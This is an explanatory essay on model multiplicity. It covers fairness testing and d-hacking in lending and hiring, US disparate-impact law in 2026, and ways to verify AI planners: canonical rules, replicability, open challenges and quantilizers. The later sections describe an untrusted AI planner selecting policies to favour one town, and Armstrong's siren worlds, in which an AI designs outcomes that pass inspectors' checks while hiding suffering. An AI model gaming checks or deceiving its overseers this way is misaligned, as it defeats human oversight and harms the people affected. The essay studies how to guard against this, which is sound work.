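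These differences are between extremes, so two models picked at random would usually differ much less. Hays and colleagues also warn that lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and that models trained on that much data would probably vary less.

To study outcomes for individuals, Jain, Wang and colleagues simulated a hospital that can offer extra care to only some of its patients, using records that closely mirror those of a real hospital. In each of 250 simulations, models scored 1,000 patients on their likelihood of having several chronic illnesses in the coming year, and the hospital selected those with the highest scores. The researchers produced near-optimal models in four ways, including training on different samples and shuffling the data. Two of these models gave the same patient the same outcome about 95 per cent of the time.

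If 5 per cent of outcomes depend on the choice of model, that is 50 patients in every 1,000. But most such studies measure a model's output, which a loan officer or recruiter may overrule. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have seldom tested whether differences between equally accurate models affect the final decision.

### Passing a fairness test without being fair

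A developer who wants a model that treats groups equally can train many and keep the one with the smallest gap on a test sample. That gap will be small partly by luck. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls choosing a model this way discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers rerun an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. Developers can do this deliberately or by accident.

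As a rough calculation, suppose every model a lender trains has a true gap of 10 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates, and the lender tests each model on a different random sample of 500 men and 500 women. If each model approves about half of the applicants, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 3 points. The smallest measured gap among ten models will be about 5 points. Among a hundred it will be about 2, which the lender can report even though every model has a true gap of 10.

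Black, Gillis and Hall demonstrated the problem with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four standard types of model on ten random training and test splits of the data, using software that tries to equalise approval rates for men and women. In a separate experiment, they trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby.

| Model type | Average gap, ten divisions | Gap on one chosen division | Gap in Suffolk County | Gap in the rural area |
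|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 30.6% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

Logistic regression was by far the least equal on average, but it looked the most equal on one of the ten divisions. A lender that preferred it for other reasons could publish only that result. The Suffolk County experiment shows a different danger. The gap grew for all four models when the applicants changed, and a larger test sample from Suffolk County would not have revealed this.

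Testing positions together or separately can also change whether a hiring method appears fair. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a method deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions failed for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. An earlier study by pymetrics's researchers had reported only the combined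 figures. Nothing in the data suggests that pymetrics meant to hide anything, and the company tried to remove bias from every model it built.

Black, Gillis and Hall propose several safeguards:

- Developers should measure fairness on many divisions of the data and report the uncertainty, as they already do for accuracy.
- They should register their fairness tests in advance and record every analysis they run before choosing a model.
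- Vendors should give customers a simple tool for testing a model on their own applicants.
- Regulators should test models on a set of imaginary applicants that developers have not seen, and change the set regularly so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

Testing the final model once on fresh data would remove the luck in the lender example, provided the lender could not choose another model after a bad result. Citizens' assemblies have the same problem with redraws. Fresh data from Suffolk County would still provide little information about rural applicants, so the regulator's test is the more useful protection when a model will be used in many places.

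### A duty to search for a less discriminatory model

Under the US disparate-impact doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The burden of proof shifts between the parties more formally than in the districting cases. The person suing must show that the practice causes a substantial disparity, and the firm can answer that it serves a business need. The firm still loses if another practice would meet the same need with less disparity.

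If retraining a model can produce a less discriminatory alternative, the firm is much better placed than an applicant to find it. Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a firm defending a model should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. They also want new regulations to require developers to search for less discriminatory models and use them.

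Critics reply that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues developed a rule for stopping. Suppose a lender has trained t models and the smallest gap so far is u. The lender needs a limit on how much one more model is likely to reduce it. With 95 per cent confidence, whenever the lender stops, the chance that the next model will beat the best so far is at most

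p = 1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

A gap cannot shrink below zero, so the expected improvement is at most p × u. The lender stops when this falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. For a best gap so far of 5 percentage points, the formula gives:

| Models trained | Upper limit on the chance that the next is better | Upper limit on the expected improvement |
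|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.37 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.05 points |

The limits are cautious. Before training, each of 101 models is equally likely to be the best, so the last has about a 1 per cent chance. The formula gives 7.4 per cent because it allows for an unlucky run of models so far and for a lender that looks at the results before deciding when to stop. In the experiments, the gains became small sooner than the limits suggest, and each model after about the 60th reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point.

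Hays and colleagues trained about four million models for an estimated $165, so computing cost was not much of an obstacle at this scale. Training on a large bank's records would cost more, but they still show that the objection about endless searching can be answered.

The certificate covers only one more run of the same training process, so a lender that starts with poor data or an unsuitable method can obtain a valid certificate for a poor model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues for comparing different types of model as well, using mortgage lending as its example. The certificate also depends on an assumption about how much of each small measured gap is due to chance.

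Jain, Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect that retraining will miss some of the best alternatives. In their hospital data, the Black patients whom the models selected were sicker than the selected white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Even in the fairest selection from any near-optimal model, Black patients had on average about 1.2 times as many illnesses as white patients. In other selections with just as many qualified patients, they had about 0.9 times as many. But the researchers found those selections by using the patients' later illnesses, which a hospital cannot know in advance, so a hospital would probably need better data to find fairer selections.

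For simple models, it is possible to search directly for a less discriminatory alternative. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, minimise the disparity between groups while keeping the model's error rates within strict limits. This can show that a lender's model caused unnecessary disparity, which gives applicants and regulators evidence to use in court. The ambulance towns would measure their payoff range by the same method.

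Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe four limits on such searches. One is that a model with less disparity in the available data may not have less among new applicants. A duty to search gives firms a reason to report the smallest disparity they can find, even if it may not hold for new applicants, so the duty needs the safeguards against d-hacking.

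### Random choice and repeated refusals

Searching for the most equal model helps groups, but not a person whom every lender's model refuses. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by one firm is not normally a moral wrong. But if many firms use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, the same arbitrary judgement can shut a person out of many opportunities, and they think this does wrong the person. They propose that firms choose at random among equally good models.

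Suppose ten banks each approve 60 per cent of applicants. If all ten use the same model, they all refuse the same 40 per cent. If their decisions were independent, all ten would refuse only about one applicant in 10,000.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in the pymetrics data. Applicants play a set of online games, and pymetrics reuses their results for any other job they apply for within 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendations. If the decisions were independent and each had the average refusal rate of 41.8 per cent, that would happen to about one person in 6,000. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52, although many of those may have been for jobs the person would never want.

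It is less clear how much of the excess in repeated refusals comes from sharing a vendor. Ten unconnected employers would also refuse a weak candidate more often than average. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier experiment on 108 large US firms, in which repeated refusals were no more common than chance would predict. But that experiment used invented résumés designed to be equally appealing, so it had no weak candidates. The comparison therefore probably overstates the vendor's effect.

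*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) makes the more basic objection that employers with identical rankings still cannot all hire the same person. Once the top candidates have taken jobs, the remaining employers move down the list, so a shared algorithm need not leave more people unemployed, though it may change who is unemployed. That change matters most if the people left without jobs tend to belong to one race or sex. The objection is weaker for lending, because a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score has no vacancy to fill and so no reason to move down the list.

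Choosing a model at random can help only if the models disagree, and near-optimal models mostly agree. In the hospital simulations, between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients got no place under any of the models, depending on how the researchers produced the models. Buying from different vendors may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different companies' language models tend to make the same mistakes, and simulates the effects on hiring.

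Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose drawing lots among people rather than among models. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a scarce good because of need, merit or desert. Someone with a stronger claim should have a better chance, but a slightly weaker claim should not reduce a person's chance to zero. A model only estimates how strong each claim is, so always following its ranking also repeats its errors.

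Jain, Wang and colleagues tested a partial lottery of this kind. With 100 places, the 75 people with the highest scores would get one automatically, and the next 50 would draw lots for the remaining 25. The share of places that went to qualified patients was at most about 2 percentage points lower than with the near-optimal models, and in one of the four main settings it was no lower. The loss is small and borderline patients get an even chance, but the lottery doesn't help qualified patients with low scores.

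People may not accept a lottery. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence of a strong aversion to any randomisation in automated decisions. Lotteries also suit loans less well than hospital places, because someone who wins a loan and cannot repay it may end up worse off. A lender should therefore restrict the draw to people whose predicted risk is close to the cutoff.

Random choice also conflicts with the duty to search. A lender that picks a near-optimal model at random can expect an average gap between groups, rather than the smallest gap it could have found. But if every lender searches for the smallest gap using similar data, their models may become more alike, and the same people may be refused more often. A lender could reduce the conflict by searching for several models with small gaps and picking one of them at random.

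### Leaving the choice to the developer

The case for letting the developer choose the model is strongest when there are many lenders with different models. Someone refused by one bank can then apply to another, and Creel and Hellman's argument gives little reason to object to any one bank's choice. The developer also knows the business best and can weigh small differences in accuracy against cost, speed and ease of explanation.

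The case is much weaker when a few vendors supply most of the market. By May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used the hiring vendor HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. One developer's choice can then affect an applicant's chances at dozens of firms.

Ignoring a model's effects does not make the choice neutral either. In the experiments by Hays and colleagues, a developer who trained one model and never looked at its effects would have got a large or small racial gap by luck. A developer who does look can choose a large gap as easily as a small one, and nobody can tell from the accuracy figures which happened. If developers recorded the accuracy and racial gap of every model they trained, an outsider could see where the chosen model stood in the range. Developers could easily keep such a record, even where the law leaves the decision to them.

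### US law in late 2026

In lending, federal agencies have largely returned the choice among equally accurate models to developers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in all kinds of credit, and from 1977 its implementing regulation referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes that regulation, was still encouraging lenders to search for less discriminatory models in 2023. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to stop using disparate impact.

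On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test, effective 21 July. The bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The CFPB argues that a ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex does not cover a policy's unintended effects (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

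Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

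The rule also leaves other laws in place. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep their own strict rules. A national lender may therefore still need to search for alternatives, at least for some loans and in some states.

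The main federal law on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress added disparate impact liability to the statute in 1991, so agencies cannot remove it by changing a regulation, and workers can still sue. But the executive order also covers employment, and Bommasani and colleagues consider its effect on future policy unclear.

New Jersey's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and by early September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association had sued to block them. It argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same objection could apply to any search for a less discriminatory model, because the developer has to compare models by their effects on racial groups, even if the chosen model never uses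 an applicant's race. A court would have to decide whether that comparison is itself discrimination.

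## An AI planner that must return one predetermined policy

A lender's developer can train a hundred models and show the regulator only one. An AI planner can likewise generate many policies and show only one, and it can do so much faster. If Ashby and Burton's ambulance dispatcher is such a planner, using the Nash rule with a 1 per cent tolerance, it can give Ashby any share of the extra crew's time from 0.45 to 0.55.

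The towns could instead agree on a canonical rule, which permits exactly one policy, and have the verifier reject all others. The planner would still do the hard work of finding that policy, but it would have no choice about which one to return. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) describes a similar problem in cryptography. A central authority publishes a number that everyone's encryption relies on, and it may have picked one that it secretly knows how to exploit. Requiring the authority to prove that its number is the canonical one prevents this.

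### Breaking ties with a second criterion

The two firms with ten hours of machine time have two plans tied at 98 points. One runs A's long job and B's short one, and the other runs both of B's jobs. A second criterion can decide between them. *On iteratively regularized first-order methods for simple bilevel optimization* (Samadi, Burbano and Yousefian, 2025) calls this approach optimal solution selection and lists uses in portfolio choice and in training large models.

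Lexicographic order ranks plans as a dictionary ranks words. The firms list the four jobs in some order. To compare two plans, they find the first job on the list that only one of them runs, and that plan wins. This always leaves a single plan, because two different plans must differ somewhere, but the result depends on the list:

| Second criterion | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic order, A's jobs listed first | 60 | 38 |
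| Lexicographic order, B's jobs listed first | 0 | 98 |
| Largest minimum payoff | 60 | 38 |
| Smallest sum of squared payoffs | 60 | 38 |

The sum of squares is strictly convex, meaning its value halfway between two different points is always lower than the average of its values at those points. If the parties can mix policies, minimizing it therefore leaves only one set of payoffs, as the Nash solution does. In the ambulance case, every split ties under the equal-weight sum, and minimizing the sum of squares selects the even split. The 2023 paper *Projection-Free Methods for Stochastic Simple Bilevel Optimization with Convex Lower-level Problem* describes the same method in machine learning, where it selects, among the models that fit best, the one whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares.

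If the parties have to commit to one plan, two plans can also tie on the sum of squares. Plans worth (60, 38) and (38, 60) to the two firms have the same sum of squares and the same minimum, so the firms would still need a lexicographic order as a last resort.

### When a tie-breaker uses up the tolerance

If the verifier allows a shortfall in the main score, a second criterion can substantially change the outcome even when there is no tie. With weights of 0.51 on Ashby and 0.49 on Burton, the only optimal policy gives Ashby the crew on every shift, but a 4 per cent tolerance permits any split. If the towns add a tie-breaker that minimises the sum of squares, it selects the even split, whose sum is 0.5 instead of 1, and so moves half of the crew's time to Burton.

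Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Functionally Constrained Algorithm Solves Convex Simple Bilevel Problems*, distinguish two standards for solving such problems. Both require the main score to be within its tolerance. An "absolute" solution must also have a second score close to the true tie-breaking value, which is 1 in this example. A "weak" solution only needs a second score no worse than that value, within a tolerance. Every split of the crew's time is a weak solution here, so a verifier that tests for weak solutions lets the planner choose any split.

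Most existing methods aim for weak solutions, and a result by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why. They study a broad class of methods that use only the slopes of the two scores at the points tried so far. For any such method and any number of steps, they prove that there is a convex problem on which the second score never improves from its starting value within those steps. This obstacle disappears if the main score is known to fall quickly enough away from its best value.

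The towns could also write the tolerance into the rule. They would fix a threshold, such as a product of at least 0.2475, and define the canonical payoffs as those with the smallest sum of squares among all policies that meet it. This defines exactly one set of payoffs, but a planner that solves the new problem only approximately needs a tolerance for that problem too.

### Proving that an answer is the canonical one

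The planner has to prove that its policy is feasible, that no policy scores higher, and that no equally good policy ranks above it on the tie-breaker. Goemans and colleagues show how to prove all three at once for linear programmes, whose objective and constraints are all linear. They number the variables and add a tiny bonus to the objective, ηx₁ + η²x₂ + η³x₃ and so on. These terms work like the bonuses in random serial dictatorship, so the new problem has exactly one optimum, the lexicographically first of the original optima.

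Under the equal-weight sum, the towns' score becomes

(1 + η)u₁ + (1 + η²)u₂, where u₁ + u₂ is at most 1.

No policy can score more than 1 + η, because a full share of the crew is worth at most that much in either town. Giving Ashby the full share scores exactly 1 + η. Any policy that gives Burton a positive share t scores t(η − η²) less, so the only optimal policy gives Burton nothing, because Ashby came first on the list.

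Checking such a proof takes about d^2 steps for a problem with d variables and constraints, while the fastest known solver in 2020 needed about d^2.37. The bonus η has to be extremely small, so the arithmetic needs many digits, but this is manageable. If the parties use a weighted sum or max-min, an AI planning problem with a known model and a moderate number of states is a linear programme, so a canonical rule is practical.

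The Nash solution is harder because its exact optimum may not be a fraction. Suppose a policy sets a number t between 0 and 1, and three parties receive payoffs of t, 1 + t and 1 − t. The product of the payoffs is t − t³, which peaks at 1/√3, or 0.57735…. Because the digits never end, the rule has to specify a rounding, say to four decimal places. The verifier can check the rounded answer using the slope of the product, 1 − 3t². The slope is positive at 0.57735 and negative at 0.57745, so the peak lies between them and the canonical answer is 0.5774. With more variables, the planner needs a more general proof. By the square-root law, determining payoffs to one part in ten thousand requires a certified gap of about one part in a hundred million.

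Jabs, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability*, made a solver for problems with several objectives produce machine-checkable proofs that it had found every Pareto-optimal combination of objective values. Writing the proofs increased the running time by 14 to 29 per cent on average, depending on the method. When several solutions share the same values, the solver returns only one of them. Which one it returns does not matter to the parties if the objectives are their payoffs, but it could matter to anyone whose interests are not among the objectives. The parties would still need a rule for choosing among the combinations.

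### Canonical answers to yes-or-no problems

Many planning problems consist of yes-or-no decisions, such as which jobs to run. A planner can find the first solution in lexicographic order by settling one decision at a time, as *Unary negation* (2013) explains for logical formulas. With A's jobs listed first, the firms' planner would proceed as follows:

1. Is there a plan that scores 98 and runs A's long job? Yes, so the job stays in.
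2. Is there one that also runs A's short job? No, because that plan scores 97.
3. Is there one that runs both long jobs? No, because they need twelve hours.
4. Is there one that runs A's long job and B's short job? Yes, and this is the canonical plan.

Once the planner has found the best score, this takes at most n searches for n decisions. The final plan is enough to prove every "yes", but each "no" needs a separate proof that no such plan exists.

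In the 1980s the computer scientist Mark Krentel showed that finding the lexicographically first solution is, in general, as hard as anything an efficient program could compute by asking a perfect solver for NP problems a long series of questions, each depending on earlier answers. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Finding any solution at all is probably easier. Reith and Vollmer (1998) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae* that, for each restricted type of formula they examined, finding the lexicographically first solution is either easy or as hard as in the general case.

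Proving that an answer is canonical may be impossible in practice even if the planner can find it. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) studied problems where any valid solution would do and the verifier can check validity directly. They asked whether an untrusted planner could convince the verifier, in a fixed number of exchanges, that its solution is the canonical one. For the hardest problems in NP, such a proof would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems that most experts believe never ends. This holds for any canonical rule, not only lexicographic order. They found such a proof for one well-known problem, matching up the points of two networks that have the same shape.

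These results concern the worst case, and the extra computation a canonical rule requires depends on what the planner already had to prove. If any valid plan would do, the rule turns an easy check into a very hard one. If the planner already has to prove that no plan scores higher than its own, it must also prove that no equally good plan ranks above it, which is more work of the same kind. Power-market operators usually run out of time before they finish proving that no plan scores higher, so they could not use this sort of rule.

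### Programs that nearly always give the same answer

Many planners make random choices as they search, so two honest runs may return different policies. In 2011 Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser proposed what are now called pseudodeterministic algorithms, which make random choices but almost always give the same answer to the same problem. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) lists known examples for constructing prime numbers, pairing up the points of a network and several other tasks. The main open question is still whether every problem that a randomised program can solve efficiently also has an efficient pseudodeterministic algorithm. *A Note on Unconditional Subexponential-Time Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms for BPP Search Problems* (2017) answers it only for much slower programs and under further restrictions.

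A program that must consistently return the same answer can need much more computation, even for a trivial task. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) discusses the task of finding a 1 in a list of N zeros and ones, at least half of which are ones. Checking random positions finds a 1 in about two tries. A program that must return the same position nearly every time needs at least about √N tries, or about a thousand for a list of a million.

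Gat and Goldwasser's definition assumes that every run has the same input, but a planner that learns the parties' payoffs from a survey would get different data from a second survey. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a stronger property, now called replicability. It requires two runs to return exactly the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ when they use the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) but separate samples from the same population.

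To estimate one number replicably, the program first computes an ordinary estimate. It then divides the scale into cells of equal width, shifts all the boundaries by a random amount that depends on the seed, and returns the midpoint of the cell that contains the estimate. Two close estimates will usually fall in the same cell. Keeping the rate of disagreement to ρ takes about 1/ρ² times as much data, or roughly 400 times as much for a rate of 5 per cent.

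*The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) explains that without a shared seed, no program can reliably return a single fixed answer, even when it estimates only one number. If the true value rises gradually from 0 to 1, the program's answer has to change somewhere, and near that point the sample could easily lead to either answer. For d numbers, at least d + 1 answers remain possible. The paper proves that reaching this minimum takes about d times as much data as ordinary estimation, apart from logarithmic factors. A planner that estimates ten parties' payoffs would need about ten times the data and could still return any of eleven answers.

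*From Generative to Episodic* (2025) extends replicability to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error. This result is the closest to the case of an AI planner, but the running time of its rounding step can grow exponentially with the number of quantities rounded.

Both properties help the towns check an honest planner, because the towns can run it again and expect the same policy. But somebody could still build a planner that has both properties and consistently favours Ashby.

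### Rounding makes abuse rarer but larger

Rounding might seem to stop a dishonest planner as well, since a coarse grid hides small nudges. Suppose the planner can place Ashby's payoff anywhere in an interval of width 2δ, and the towns then round it to the midpoint of a cell of width w, with w larger than 2δ and a random offset. If the whole interval lies inside one cell, the planner's choice makes no difference. With probability 2δ/w, a boundary falls inside the interval, and the planner can choose between two midpoints that are w apart. The expected difference between its best and worst options for Ashby is

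(2δ/w) × w = 2δ,

exactly what it was without rounding. In the ambulance case, 2δ is 0.10:

| Cell width w | Chance that the planner has a choice | Difference between its options | Expected difference | Largest shortfall in the product after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 81% |

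Rounding also moves payoffs by itself, so the final policy may fall well outside the original tolerance, as the last column shows.

Drawing the offset after the planner has committed to a policy does not help. A random offset raises a payoff as often and as far as it lowers it, so a planner that always submits 0.55 for Ashby will still get Ashby 0.55 on average. Over many weekly plans, Ashby's lead would grow as fast as before. For two nations that bargain once, rounding would replace a small, certain loss with a small chance of a severe one.

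Rounding works for Impagliazzo and colleagues because they only need two runs to agree, so it matters how often the answers differ but not by how much. The towns also care how far apart the answers are. If they could prove where the interval lies, they could use its midpoint instead of drawing offsets until no grid boundary fell inside the interval. Otherwise they have to shrink the interval, which requires a tighter tolerance or more data.

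### Fixing the whole computation in advance

The parties can avoid most of these difficulties by defining the canonical answer as whatever a particular program returns. They publish the program, its data, starting point, random seed, stopping rule and method of arithmetic, so that anyone can rerun it and compare the results. Svendsen (2026) observes in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that machine-learning algorithms are arguably perfectly reproducible if researchers share the code, training data and random choices. The planner still has to prove that the policy is within the tolerance, but nobody has to prove that it is the only one with some mathematical property. This also works for yes-or-no problems.

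A time limit makes the result depend on how fast or busy the computer is, as Ireland's electricity market operator noted, so the program should stop after a fixed number of steps. The result can also depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers, because it rounds as it calculates. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. A program that runs on many processors may add numbers in a different order each time. If two plans nearly tie, a difference in the sixteenth decimal place can change which one the program chooses.

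Rerunning the program takes as much computing as running it the first time, so a small town might lack the resources to do it. Goemans and colleagues point to the growing research on delegated computation, which lets a weak computer check that a powerful one ran a given program correctly.

A successful rerun proves only that the planner followed its program. If the program includes a neural network trained to favour Ashby, every rerun will favour Ashby too. The commercial solvers that always left out the twins were also repeatable. The parties therefore need a program simple enough to inspect, which probably excludes a large AI model as the final selector. If a mathematical rule defines the canonical answer and the parties require a proof of it, they could let any AI system search for it, because a bias in the search could not change which answer is canonical.

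### Who chooses the rule

A canonical rule moves the choice from the planner to whoever wrote the rule. In the firms' case, the order of four jobs on a list decides whether A gets 60 points or nothing, though the firms can at least see that order and argue about it. With a random seed, a designer can influence the result by trying many seeds in private and keeping the one they prefer, like an organiser who repeats the draw for a citizens' assembly. If different seeds give Ashby shares spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, the best of 20 gives Ashby about 0.545 on average, and every rerun with that seed will give the same result. The towns can use the same remedy here, fixing everything else first and then taking the seed from a public source.

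The rule-writer's influence matters less if the rule treats the parties alike, so that swapping their names would swap their payoffs. Rules that choose the largest minimum payoff or the smallest sum of squares do this, but a list that starts with A's jobs does not. Agreeing on the rule before anyone knows which problems it will apply to also helps. If the firms share the machine every week, they can take turns at the top of the list. Under an exact Nash solution with mixed policies, the tie-breaker has no effect on payoffs, so the parties have little reason to argue about it.

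No fixed rule can treat the parties alike in a symmetrical tie. If the only two plans are worth (60, 38) and (38, 60) to the two parties, any rule that selects one plan favours the party that gets 60.

### Letting the parties challenge the answer

The parties can try to beat the planner's answer themselves instead of asking it for a proof. The idea comes from auctions in which bidders may bid on combinations of items, such as radio licences for neighbouring regions. Finding the most valuable set of compatible bids can be too hard for the auctioneer to do with certainty. *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions* (Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad, 1998) discusses letting the bidders look for better solutions. The auctioneer publishes a provisional result, and anyone who finds a better one can submit it. Losing bidders have a strong reason to look, and submissions are easy to check.

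Open challenges remove inferior plans but cannot settle ties. Suppose the firms' planner first proposes to run both of A's jobs, for 97 points. B then submits a plan that runs both of its own jobs, for 98, leaving A with nothing. A prefers a plan worth 60 to A and 38 to B, but that also scores 98, so A's challenge fails. If A had submitted this plan first, B could not have displaced it. Without a tie-breaker, the firm that submits first gets its plan. If the firms agree beforehand that ties go to the plan with the larger minimum payoff, A's challenge succeeds no matter when A makes it.

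The deadline can also favor the last town to make a successful challenge. Suppose the dispatcher offers Burton 0.45 of the crew's time. Instead of proposing an even split, Burton can reply with a policy that gives it 0.549. That policy has a product of 0.2476, slightly better than the 0.2475 on offer, so it counts as an improvement. If the deadline then passes, Burton keeps nearly all of the advantage that Ashby had. The towns can prevent this by extending the deadline after every successful challenge. They will then move closer to an even split until the remaining improvements are too small to count.

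Challenges are useful when a proof would take too long, but they depend on the parties' ability to compete with the planner. A town without good software may never find the plan that would have helped it. If the planner is much more capable than anyone else, an inferior policy may go unchallenged because nobody can find a better one. Only a dual bound would then show how much better another policy could be.

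## An AI planner that draws its policy at random

A canonical rule permits the planner only one policy, but that policy may still do harm that the test does not measure. Ashby and Burton's verifier checks how many shifts each town gets with the extra crew, but not whether the crew gets enough sleep or whether a village between the towns loses its usual cover. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better options in a known distribution. This limits the expected amount of any harm, including harms nobody has thought of.

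### Why the best-looking option can be a bad one

Stuart Armstrong describes the danger in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagines an evil AI that can act only by designing future worlds for people to inspect and approve. The inspectors' checks are much simpler than a whole world, so the AI can design a world that passes every check but hides terrible suffering where nobody looks. Armstrong calls this a siren world. Siren worlds exist among the possible worlds even if no evil AI designs them, so a thorough enough search for worlds that pass the checks will find some.

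Armstrong also worries about "marketing worlds", which rank highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. They need not conceal anything. People who are really happy do not spend all day announcing it, so their world scores lower than one full of people who do. Adding another check does not help much, because the search then selects worlds that pass that check too.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example of the same problem, in which an AI system can give three answers:

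| Answer | How often the system gives it before optimisation | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly but badly overrates the rare one. The average quality is 0.74 without any optimisation, but a system that always picks the highest score gets only 0.4.

Armstrong suggests defining an acceptable world and choosing at random among all those that qualify, because ordinary good worlds should greatly outnumber the sirens. Searching fewer worlds also makes a siren less likely to turn up. But a thousand random worlds are unlikely to include either a siren or a good world, and Armstrong guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion.

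### The quantilizer and its bound

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives a probability to every policy the planner might propose. For the ambulances, this could be how likely an experienced human dispatcher is to use each policy. The quantilizer ranks the policies by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it draws from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

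In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps all of answer 3's 2 percentage points and 48 of answer 1's 49. It gives answer 1 in 96 per cent of cases, and the average quality is 0.88. With q = 0.1 the average is 0.80, and with q = 0.02 it always gives answer 3.

Taylor fixes q and lets the lowest accepted score follow from it. The towns have already fixed a tolerance, so for them q is whatever probability the base distribution gives to the policies that pass. The bound is the same in both cases. Write γ(π) for the base probability of policy π, A for the set of accepted policies, and q for their total probability. The planner draws each accepted policy with probability γ(π)/q. Let c(π) be any harm that is never negative. Then the expected harm is

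Σ_{π in A} γ(π)c(π)/q ≤ (1/q) Σ_{all π} γ(π)c(π).

The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. The inequality holds because the second sum includes every term in the first, plus the nonnegative terms for the rejected policies.

Nobody has to specify c for the bound to hold. It could be harm to Burton, to the crew or to the village between the towns, and the bound covers all of these at once, so parties with different worries don't need to agree on a list of harms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people can rely on such a draw without trusting any individual action in the distribution.

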